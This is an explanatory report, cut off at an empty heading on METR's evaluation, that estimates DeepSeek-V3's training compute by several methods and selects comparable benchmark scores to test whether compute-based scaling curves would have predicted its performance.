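# Would scaling laws have predicted DeepSeek-V3's benchmark scores?

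## The question and the ideas it rests on

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run it. DeepSeek trained it with about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of the same year. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company nonetheless reported performance comparable to that of the leading closed models of the time.

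Language models improve in a fairly regular way as their developers use more computation to train them. Researchers describe this pattern with fitted curves, called scaling laws, and use them to forecast how larger models will perform. We can test such a forecast on DeepSeek-V3 by fitting a curve to earlier models that relates the computation used to train each one to its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), then comparing the score the curve predicts for DeepSeek-V3 with its measured score. The model stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of one). Either number could go into the calculation, and the two put the model at very different places on the curve.

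### Why estimate capability from declared compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it against the chips used and how long they ran. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. DeepSeek-V3's training compute is below that threshold.

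So an official given a declared compute figure needs to know what it implies about the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls compute the best proxy available before deployment, but adds that it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. The study also suggests that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check is useful only if models with honestly reported compute perform roughly as the scaling curve predicts.

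DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek published its parameter count, token count and GPU-hours, and these figures are roughly consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the architecture that training would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The paper's formulas estimate the resources needed for training but don't predict performance.

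More is at stake under stricter rules, such as a ceiling on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set such a ceiling, at levels from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds only the lowest, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They chose a low figure partly because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. Both teams expect better algorithms to keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Sara Hooker went further in 2024 and questioned whether compute should be used as a proxy for risk at all. Heim and Koessler note her objection in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission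 study.

### FLOP and the rule of six

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes for the research group's database of AI models, counts such a step as two FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used in training counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

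Nobody tallies the operations of a training run one at a time. The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the 6 as follows. When a model processes a token, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the error shrinks, and this costs about twice as much: one multiplication and addition to carry the error signal back to the layer before, and another to find the parameter's own correction. EleutherAI's *transformer math* writes the sum out as $2ND$ forward plus $4ND$ backward (with $P$ in place of $N$). A parameter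 that the developer has frozen needs no correction of its own, and it accordingly costs 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, as Erben and colleagues point out.

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens thus takes about $6 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, mainly the compute for attention, the step in which the model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. This compute grows with the length of the text.

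### Training loss and benchmark scores

The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token of a text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next; the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For models of the best size for their compute, Kaplan and colleagues found

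$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

with $C_c$ a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. Later versions add a floor that the loss cannot go below. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one training regime to another.

Models' losses fall close to a smooth curve when a single team trains them all on the same data with much the same recipe. A compute-to-benchmark fit, which gives the expected benchmark score for a given training compute, is less precise because its data points are usually finished models from many developers, who differ in their data, their methods and the year they did the work. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models from 21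 families, where a family is one developer's series of models in several sizes. General capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family, but raw FLOP predicted performance on harder tasks much less well across families, probably because some developers get more capability from the same compute. DeepSeek-V3's distance from a curve fitted to many developers' models will therefore include the effect of whatever was better or worse about DeepSeek's recipe.

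The two kinds of curve also differ in shape. Loss falls along a power law, but a benchmark score cannot drop far below random guessing or rise above 100%. Very small models guess on nearly every question, so extra compute at first barely raises the score. After that, each tenfold increase in compute brings many more questions within reach. Near the top, only the hardest questions and any with faulty answer keys remain, so the curve flattens again. The score therefore traces an S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates scores in two steps. It first estimates a model's loss, then converts that loss to a score with an S-shaped function, chosen because it is flat at both ends.

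Two adjustments turn the S into a straight line. The normalised score removes the effect of guessing: with four answer options a guesser gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes $(0.70 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.60$. The log-odds then stretch out the two ends:

$$\text{log-odds}(y) = \ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + b \log_{10} C,$$

where $y$ is the normalised score and $a$ and $b$ are estimated from the earlier models. Predictions made this way always convert back to a score between 0 and 100%.

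In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted this form to 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, allowing for developer and release period. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. A gap of five points near the ceiling can therefore reflect the same tenfold increase in compute as a gap of nineteen points in the middle.

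The S-shape is a modelling choice with decent support, but other curves can fit the same points. Evidence from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, is mixed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that an S-curve gave steadier fits than a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-curve and a straight line both fitted the observed range well. The choice of curve matters most near the edge of the data and beyond it.

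### Residuals and prediction intervals

Suppose that five earlier models have these normalised scores (all the numbers are invented):

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 18% | −1.52 |
| $10^{22}$ | 25% | −1.10 |
| $10^{23}$ | 57% | 0.28 |
| $10^{24}$ | 67% | 0.71 |
| $10^{25}$ | 83% | 1.59 |

The least-squares line through the log-odds rises by 0.80 for each tenfold increase in compute. At $10^{24}$ FLOP it gives log-odds of 0.79, or a score of 69%. A new model trained with the same compute scores 85%. Its residual, the measured score minus the predicted one, is 16 percentage points, or 0.94 in log-odds.

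Dividing the log-odds residual by the slope converts it into a multiple of compute, called the compute-equivalent factor. Here $0.94/0.80$ is about 1.18 powers of ten, so the line would predict 85% at about 15 times the compute.

Is 16 points a lot? The five earlier models do not sit exactly on the line either, so even an ordinary newcomer would miss it by something. A prediction interval is the range in which a new model's score should fall with a stated probability if the fit is right. In log-odds it runs from

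$$\hat{\ell} - t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat{\ell} + t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}.$$

Here $\hat{\ell}$ is the predicted log-odds, $s$ the typical scatter of the earlier models around the line, $n$ their number, $x_i$ their log compute with mean $\bar{x}$, and $x_0$ the log compute of the new model. The multiplier $t$ depends on the chosen probability and on $n$. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of individual models, $1/n$ for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the remaining term for uncertainty about its slope. This last term grows as $x_0$ moves away from $\bar{x}$. With $s = 0.25$ and $t = 2.35$, the 90% interval in the example runs from 53% to 81%. The new model's score lies outside this interval, so it would be surprising, but the interval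 is wide enough that a score of 80% would not have been.

Real scatter is also large. Mertens and colleagues found that about 47% of the variation in log-odds remained after accounting for compute, release period and developer. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this remaining variation got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, so a compute-equivalent factor of 3 or 4 would not be unusual among these models. The condition "if the fit is right" fails if the new model comes from a later period with better methods than the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI, which uses such fits in reverse to estimate undisclosed training compute, restricted its fit for leading 2024 models to ones at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

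### How DeepSeek-V3 routes a token

DeepSeek-V3 was the third main model in its line. *Large Language Models for Education and Research* (2025) lists a first version with 67 billion parameters in January 2024 and a second with 236 billion in June. DeepSeek gave the third 671 billion parameters and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 doesn't use most of those parameters for any given token. A language model of this type is a stack of layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers work this way. Each has 256 routed experts, of which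 8 run on a given token, plus one shared expert that runs on every token.

The token reaches the layer's experts as a list of 7,168 numbers, $u$. Every routed expert $i$ has a list of the same length, $e_i$, and the match between the two gives an affinity between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \text{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i).$$

The layer adds a small bias to each affinity and activates the eight experts with the highest totals. During training, an automatic rule lowers the bias of an expert that has been getting too many tokens and raises it for one that has been getting too few; otherwise a handful of experts could end up with most of the work. The bias affects only the selection. To combine the results, the layer divides each selected affinity by the sum of all eight, which gives weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, and computes

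$$u + F_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{selected}} g_i F_i(u),$$

where $F$ stands for an expert's calculation. The next layer has its own 256 experts and makes its own selection.

Only 9 of the 257 experts in a layer process a given token. Together with attention and the other parts that always run, they make up the 37 billion active parameters, about 5.5% of the total. The number of operations the chips carry out depends on the active parameters, and both Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues count only those in $6ND$. The experts that a token doesn't use still contribute to the model, because other tokens have trained them and the model can draw on what they store. Using total parameters in $6ND$ multiplies the result by 18. This overstates the number of operations performed, but it shows how much the verdict on DeepSeek-V3 depends on treating it as a 37-billion-parameter model.

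### The order of the calculation

1. Work out DeepSeek-V3's training compute from its parameters and tokens, once with active parameters (the active count) and once with total parameters (the total count).
2. Choose the measured scores. A score depends on the test setup, meaning the prompt, the number of worked examples, the sampling settings and the rules for reading answers, so the new model and the earlier ones need setups that match.
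3. Choose the earlier models and the curve.
4. Put the active count into the curve, subtract the predicted scores from the measured ones, and compare the residuals with the prediction interval.
5. Do the same with the total count.

Two matters of interpretation follow: what experiments on mixture-of-experts models say about the right count, and why DeepSeek-V3 scored above the prediction.

The benchmark scores, the parameter and token counts, and the rule $C \approx 6ND$ come from published work. No published study seems to have made exactly this comparison, so the predicted scores for DeepSeek-V3 are this report's own calculations, as are the residuals, intervals and compute-equivalent factors derived from them. Mertens and colleagues come closest, as they estimate how efficiently DeepSeek as a company turns compute into MMLU-Pro scores.

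## Counting DeepSeek-V3's training compute

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule of six gives an active count of

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the same formula gives the total count:

$$6 \times (671 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.0 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

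The active count is a third of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, and the total count is six times that threshold.

Anyone can check the parameter counts, because the model's files are public. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, added up the matrices layer by layer and got 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek is the only source for the token count, so it helps to ask whether the declared hardware could have processed that many tokens in the declared time.

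### The hardware check

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 chip with slower connections to its neighbours, which NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the time spent on each stage:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% |
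| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | |

Pre-training took $2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \approx 9.6 \times 10^{9}$ GPU-seconds. Dividing the active count by this gives about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second per GPU. The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is $9.89 \times 10^{14}$, so utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, was about 35%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s.

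The total count fails this test because it would require each GPU to perform $6.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, about six times the 16-bit peak and three times the 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek's engineers later published measured training speeds in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which reports one training step every 19.9 seconds. The technical report gives a batch size of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens for most of the run. Together, these figures imply 273 billion tokens a day, which matches the daily figure in the later paper. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. The later paper also reports a speed of $3.85 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per GPU, which is somewhat higher than the result from the rule of six because it includes attention.

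NVIDIA, which made DeepSeek's chips, has roughly matched DeepSeek's reported training speed using its own software. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training the same architecture on 1,024 H100s, also in 8-bit arithmetic and on sequences of the same length. Each chip reached $3.68 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, within 5% of DeepSeek's speed.

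### Why GPU-hours alone suggested twice as much

An early estimate, made when the model came out, put training compute at about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It started from the GPU-hours, took the chip's 8-bit peak as $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and assumed 40% utilisation:

$$(1.4 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (2.8 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

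The 40% figure is the weak point because it implies $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per GPU, about 45% more than Zhao and colleagues measured and about 50% more than NVIDIA achieved over a year later.

Utilisation fell short partly because DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and the choice of experts at higher than 8-bit precision, where the chips are slower. It ran most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic.

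Moving data between GPUs was a larger overhead. Each layer's experts were spread across 64 GPUs, so most tokens had to travel to other GPUs and back at every layer. DeepSeek reports that communication would have taken about as long as computation if it had not overlapped the two, and it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU to handle the traffic. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that just sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass would have taken 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two networks. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B but under half for DeepSeek-V3.

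Epoch AI calculated a utilisation of about 23%, lower than the 35% above, because it divided the same number of operations by an 8-bit peak of $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. That peak is for the plug-in card version of the H800, but Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek used the faster SXM version. The SXM version's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, so utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak is 17%.

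The count based on active parameters is more reliable than the GPU-hour estimate of $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which relies on a guess about utilisation. With the measured speed in place of that guess, the GPU-hour method gives $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training, which removes most of the gap between the two estimates.

### What the rule of six leaves out

The remaining difference, between 3.3 and 3.7, is nearly all attention. In each of the 61 layers, 128 attention heads compare the current token with the earlier ones. Each comparison multiplies 192 pairs of numbers, and combining the results takes another 128 multiplications per earlier token. DeepSeek pre-trained on sequences of about 4,096 tokens, so a token had on average 2,048 others before it. At the usual 6 FLOP per multiplication, attention costs

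$$6 \times 61 \times 128 \times (192 + 128) \times 2{,}048 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP per token}.$$

The parameters account for about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, which brings the total to $2.5 \times 10^{11}$. Zhao and colleagues give the same figure.

During training, DeepSeek-V3 also had an extra module that predicted the token after next, which the model can run without afterwards. DeepSeek's notes on the model's files list 1.5 billion active parameters for the module, or 2.4 billion with the shared embedding table. I use the smaller number because the table only involves lookups, and the module then adds about 4% to the training compute.

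After pre-training, DeepSeek extended the model to longer texts in two phases of 1,000 steps each, at lengths of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The two phases covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training total. But attention takes far more compute at these lengths, and in the second phase it took several times as much as all the parameters did. The table combines the compute figures, which, apart from the first row, are estimates based on the published dimensions and GPU-hours.

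| Part of the final run | FLOP | Relative to the active count |
|---|---|---|
| Active count, $6ND$ | $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ | 100% |
| Attention during pre-training | $0.45 \times 10^{24}$ | 14% |
| Extra token-prediction module | $0.14 \times 10^{24}$ | 4% |
| Extension to longer texts | $0.10 \times 10^{24}$ | 3% |
| Post-training | $0.01 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.2% |
| Total | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 121% |

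The rule is more accurate for large dense models. Zhao and colleagues give 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B, within 1% of $6N$. Using $6ND$ for every model therefore makes DeepSeek-V3 look slightly more compute-efficient than it is, because the rule leaves out a larger share of its compute than of Llama's.

### Research, ablations and the R1 outputs

All these figures cover only the run that produced the released model. The technical report states that its costs exclude earlier research and ablations, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to measure its effect. In one such trial, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training by training a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. At the 155 billion FLOP per token that Zhao and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V2, the two runs together would have taken about $3 \times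 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 8% of the compute for pre-training DeepSeek-V3.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full amount. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives a guess of two to four times the reported compute for the pre-training experiments, or roughly 7 to 13 × $10^{24}$ FLOP on top of the final run. Estimates for other companies make that plausible. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Final runs' share of actual operations could be higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

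This comparison should exclude DeepSeek's research compute because the figures for the earlier models also cover only their final runs. Including DeepSeek's experiments but not Meta's or Alibaba's would bias the result.

The outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, are harder to account for. In post-training, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on text from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training are too few to include training the R1-series model, so some of what DeepSeek-V3 learned came from compute that isn't in the table.

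DeepSeek didn't say how much compute R1 took. Epoch AI estimated that the main stage of its reinforcement learning ran for 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempted answers per question and about 4,000 tokens per answer, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI guessed the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, and it could be half as large, while a second stage of similar size would double the total. DeepSeek built the released R1 on DeepSeek-V3's own base model, so it isn't quite the right model to count. Interconnects names an earlier version, R1-Lite, as the source of the text. If R1-Lite's reinforcement learning took as much compute as Epoch AI estimated for R1, including it would raise the active count by about 19%. How much the R1 text raised the benchmark scores is a question for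 the explanations of the gap.

### Are the declared figures credible?

The technical report priced the GPU-hours at \$2 each, for a total of \$5.6 million, and many people doubted so low a figure. Much of the argument was about money. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the "\$6M" headline wrong as a cost for the model because it left out research, staff and equipment. DeepSeek had itself said in the technical report that the figure excluded research. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, shared with its parent hedge fund, and that its servers had cost about \$1.6 billion. They didn't claim that the final run took more GPU-hours than DeepSeek declared.

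A stronger charge is that DeepSeek under-reported the run itself. Interconnects points out that a Chinese company under export controls would naturally like to be seen doing more with less, so DeepSeek had a possible motive. It may also have had the capacity for a larger run, because 50,000 GPUs could supply the declared hours in under two and a half days. The hardware check can't settle the matter, because it tests the ratio of tokens to GPU-hours, and that ratio would be the same if DeepSeek had halved both numbers before publishing them.

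Epoch AI nonetheless finds it implausible that DeepSeek hid compute. It considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size, and the GPU-hours, if anything, high for the amount of arithmetic involved. One argument that DeepSeek used more is that Llama 3 70B scores lower despite taking about twice DeepSeek-V3's $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch AI attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better algorithms. Whether or not that is right, the argument for hidden compute can't be used here, because it assumes that scores follow from compute, which the comparison is meant to test.

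No outsider has audited the run, so some doubt is reasonable. But the step times, batch size, token count and GPU-hours agree across two documents published months apart, and nobody has produced evidence of a larger run. The declared figures are a sound basis for the calculation, as long as its result would still hold if they were off by a sizeable amount.

### The range, and how much it matters

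A fair range for the final run is 3.3 to 4.0 × $10^{24}$ FLOP. The low end is based only on the active parameters, and the high end adds compute for attention, the extra module and the later training stages. The predictions will use the low end because the compute figures for most earlier models were calculated the same way.

If the true figure were twice as high, the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79 from Mertens and colleagues would add $0.79 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.24$ to the log-odds. A predicted score would rise from 50% to 56%, from 70% to 75%, or from 90% to 92%. Moving from the bottom of the range to the top would raise a prediction of 50% by less than two points. Both shifts are small compared with the 28-point prediction interval in the invented example.

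On the same slope, the eighteenfold jump from the active count to the total count would lift a prediction of 50% to 73%.

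## Choosing which measured scores to compare

Training compute gives DeepSeek-V3's position along the curve, but the comparison also needs a measured score. DeepSeek published results on dozens of benchmarks for two versions of the model, and outside groups ran some of the same tests and got different numbers. A score is usable only if enough earlier models were evaluated on the same version of the test with the same setup. Otherwise, part of the residual would come from differences in the test or setup.

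### What the benchmarks test

The comparison leaves out MMLU because DeepSeek-V3's score of 88.5% is too close to the test's ceiling to be a good test of whether the model beat a prediction. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU as 57 sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, from elementary to professional level, which students collected from free online sources. By 2024 the test no longer separated the best models. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023 and most leading models were still at 86% or 87% a year later. One reason is that some questions have wrong answer keys or no answer, which puts the ceiling below 100%.

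Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro as a harder replacement for MMLU. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of eight small models could answer, added university-level science and mathematics problems, and had GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong options to raise the number of options from four to ten. Experts then deleted any options marked wrong that they found to be correct. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and random guessing scores just over 10%. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

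GPQA (Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Random guessing would score 25% on average. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), highly skilled non-experts scored only 34%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that Epoch AI describes as challenging and of higher quality. A sample question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart.

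*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. MATH Level 5 consists of the 1,324 level 5 problems among the 5,000 set aside for testing. The model has to produce the answer itself, so it would score almost nothing by guessing. On 20 problems drawn from all levels, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

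An earlier scaling forecast for MATH was far too pessimistic. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 6.9%, and they calculated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6% before any post-training, with fewer than $10^{12}$ parameters. The 2021 models were on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where scores give almost no information about the steep part.

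### Base model, chat model and independent runs

DeepSeek tested both the base model (the network before post-training) and the chat model, which most people use. The table compares the scores in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* with those from independent runs of the chat model, reported in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* and Vals AI's *DeepSeek V3*. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks other developers' models, lists its science test simply as GPQA.

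| Benchmark | DeepSeek, base | DeepSeek, chat | Epoch AI, chat | Vals AI, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.1% | 88.5% | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 75.9% | – | 73.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 59.1% | 57% | 54.0% |
| MATH, all levels | 61.6% | – | – | – |
| MATH-500 | – | 90.2% | – | 80.4% |
| MATH Level 5 | – | – | 65% | – |

On MMLU-Pro, the chat model scored 11.5 points higher than the base model, although post-training took only 0.2% of the compute. Based on the slope from Mertens and colleagues, a gain of that size corresponds to about a fivefold increase in compute. Some of the difference comes from how DeepSeek tested the two models. It scored the base model on the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, without having it write anything. For the chat model, DeepSeek followed the benchmark creators' protocol, in which a model is given five worked examples and reasons step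 by step before answering. Wang and colleagues found that such reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points.

The choice between base and chat scores also changes how DeepSeek-V3 compares with other models. In DeepSeek's tests, its base model beat Llama 3.1 405B's by 11.6 points on MMLU-Pro, but its chat model won by only 2.6. Putting a base score on a curve fitted to chat scores would make DeepSeek-V3 look much worse than it is. Epoch AI tests only chat models, so the comparison uses chat scores throughout.

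Even the same chat model can get different scores on the same benchmark in different runs. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. DeepSeek's table also lists Claude at 65%, six points above DeepSeek-V3, but in Epoch AI's runs DeepSeek-V3 scored two points higher than Claude.

Epoch AI suspects that evaluation settings are responsible but can't identify the exact cause, because developers often don't publish their prompts. In its own tests, Epoch AI gives the model no worked examples, tells it to reason step by step, and leaves the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at the provider's default. Answers in the wrong format get no points. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek used the GPQA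 prompt from OpenAI's simple-evals library and capped answers at 8,192 tokens.

An open-weight model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running several newer open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and the choice of host affected scores more than anything else in the setup. Vals AI ran DeepSeek-V3 through Fireworks, which may be part of why the scores Vals AI measured are lower.

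Epoch AI's scores are the natural choice for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Epoch ran both tests on old and new models, large and small, with the same code, and linked the results to its compute estimates where it had them. It doesn't run MMLU-Pro, so that score has to come from elsewhere. DeepSeek's 75.9% is the best match, though an imperfect one, for other chat scores obtained with the protocol of MMLU-Pro's creators. DeepSeek and Wang and colleagues both report 72.6% for GPT-4o, but for what appears to be the same DeepSeek-V2 chat model, DeepSeek reports 58.5% and Wang and colleagues report 54.8%. Using Vals AI's lower MMLU-Pro score for DeepSeek-V3 would divide the compute-equivalent factor by about 1.4.

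### MATH-500 and the March 2025 update

DeepSeek didn't report a MATH Level 5 score, and it would be tempting to use its 90.2% on MATH-500 instead. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems that LLM Stats' *MATH-500* describes as covering multiple difficulty levels. Level 5 makes up about 26% of the full test set. If its share of MATH-500 is similar, and DeepSeek-V3 gets 65% of those problems right, an overall score of 90.2% would require

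$$\frac{90.2 - 0.265 \times 65}{0.735} \approx 99\%$$

on the easier four levels. That is barely possible, so the gap between 65% and 90.2% probably reflects a difference in test setup as well as in difficulty. Vals AI's 80.4% would require a more ordinary 86%. Either way, putting DeepSeek's MATH-500 score on a curve fitted to MATH Level 5 would add 25 points to the residual without the model being any better.

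Only the December scores belong in this comparison. The March 2025 update's scores are easy to include by mistake because DeepSeek kept the name. According to DeepSeek's figures, which Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* reproduces, the update raised MMLU-Pro from 75.9% to 81.2% and GPQA from 59.1% to 68.4%. On MMLU-Pro alone, the improvement would look like the effect of two and a half times the compute. The active count is for the December model and doesn't include any further training that went into the update. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)* lists the newer version as a separate model.

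### How precise is 57%?

GPQA Diamond is a small test. If its questions are a random sample of all the questions its authors might have written, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{198}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%. DeepSeek's 59.1% and Vals AI's 54.0% are both within one standard error of Epoch AI's score, so the three results are compatible. Running the test many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but there are still only 198 questions. Correcting for guessing stretches the error along with the score, to 4.7 points on the normalised scale.

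This somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the comparison. The earlier models answered the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised their scores too, which would have raised the curve. The remaining uncertainty is that these questions may have happened to suit DeepSeek-V3 better than the earlier models.

The same formula gives 1.3 points for MATH Level 5 and 0.4 for MMLU-Pro. For MMLU-Pro, differences in test setup are the bigger worry.

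Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that eight developers reported for their best models with scores from its own runs, and found no statistically significant difference for any model. The reported scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and the largest overstatement was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's model in the comparison was R1, with a reported score of 71.5% and a measured score of 71.7%.

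That is reassuring about DeepSeek, but the test was weak. With standard errors of two to three points, it could detect only gaps of roughly four to six points or more. It also covered only one model per developer. For Anthropic that was Claude Opus 4.1, so the test didn't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ten-point gap it would easily have detected. The gap for DeepSeek-V3 is 2.1 points, or 0.6 standard errors.

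### METR's evaluation

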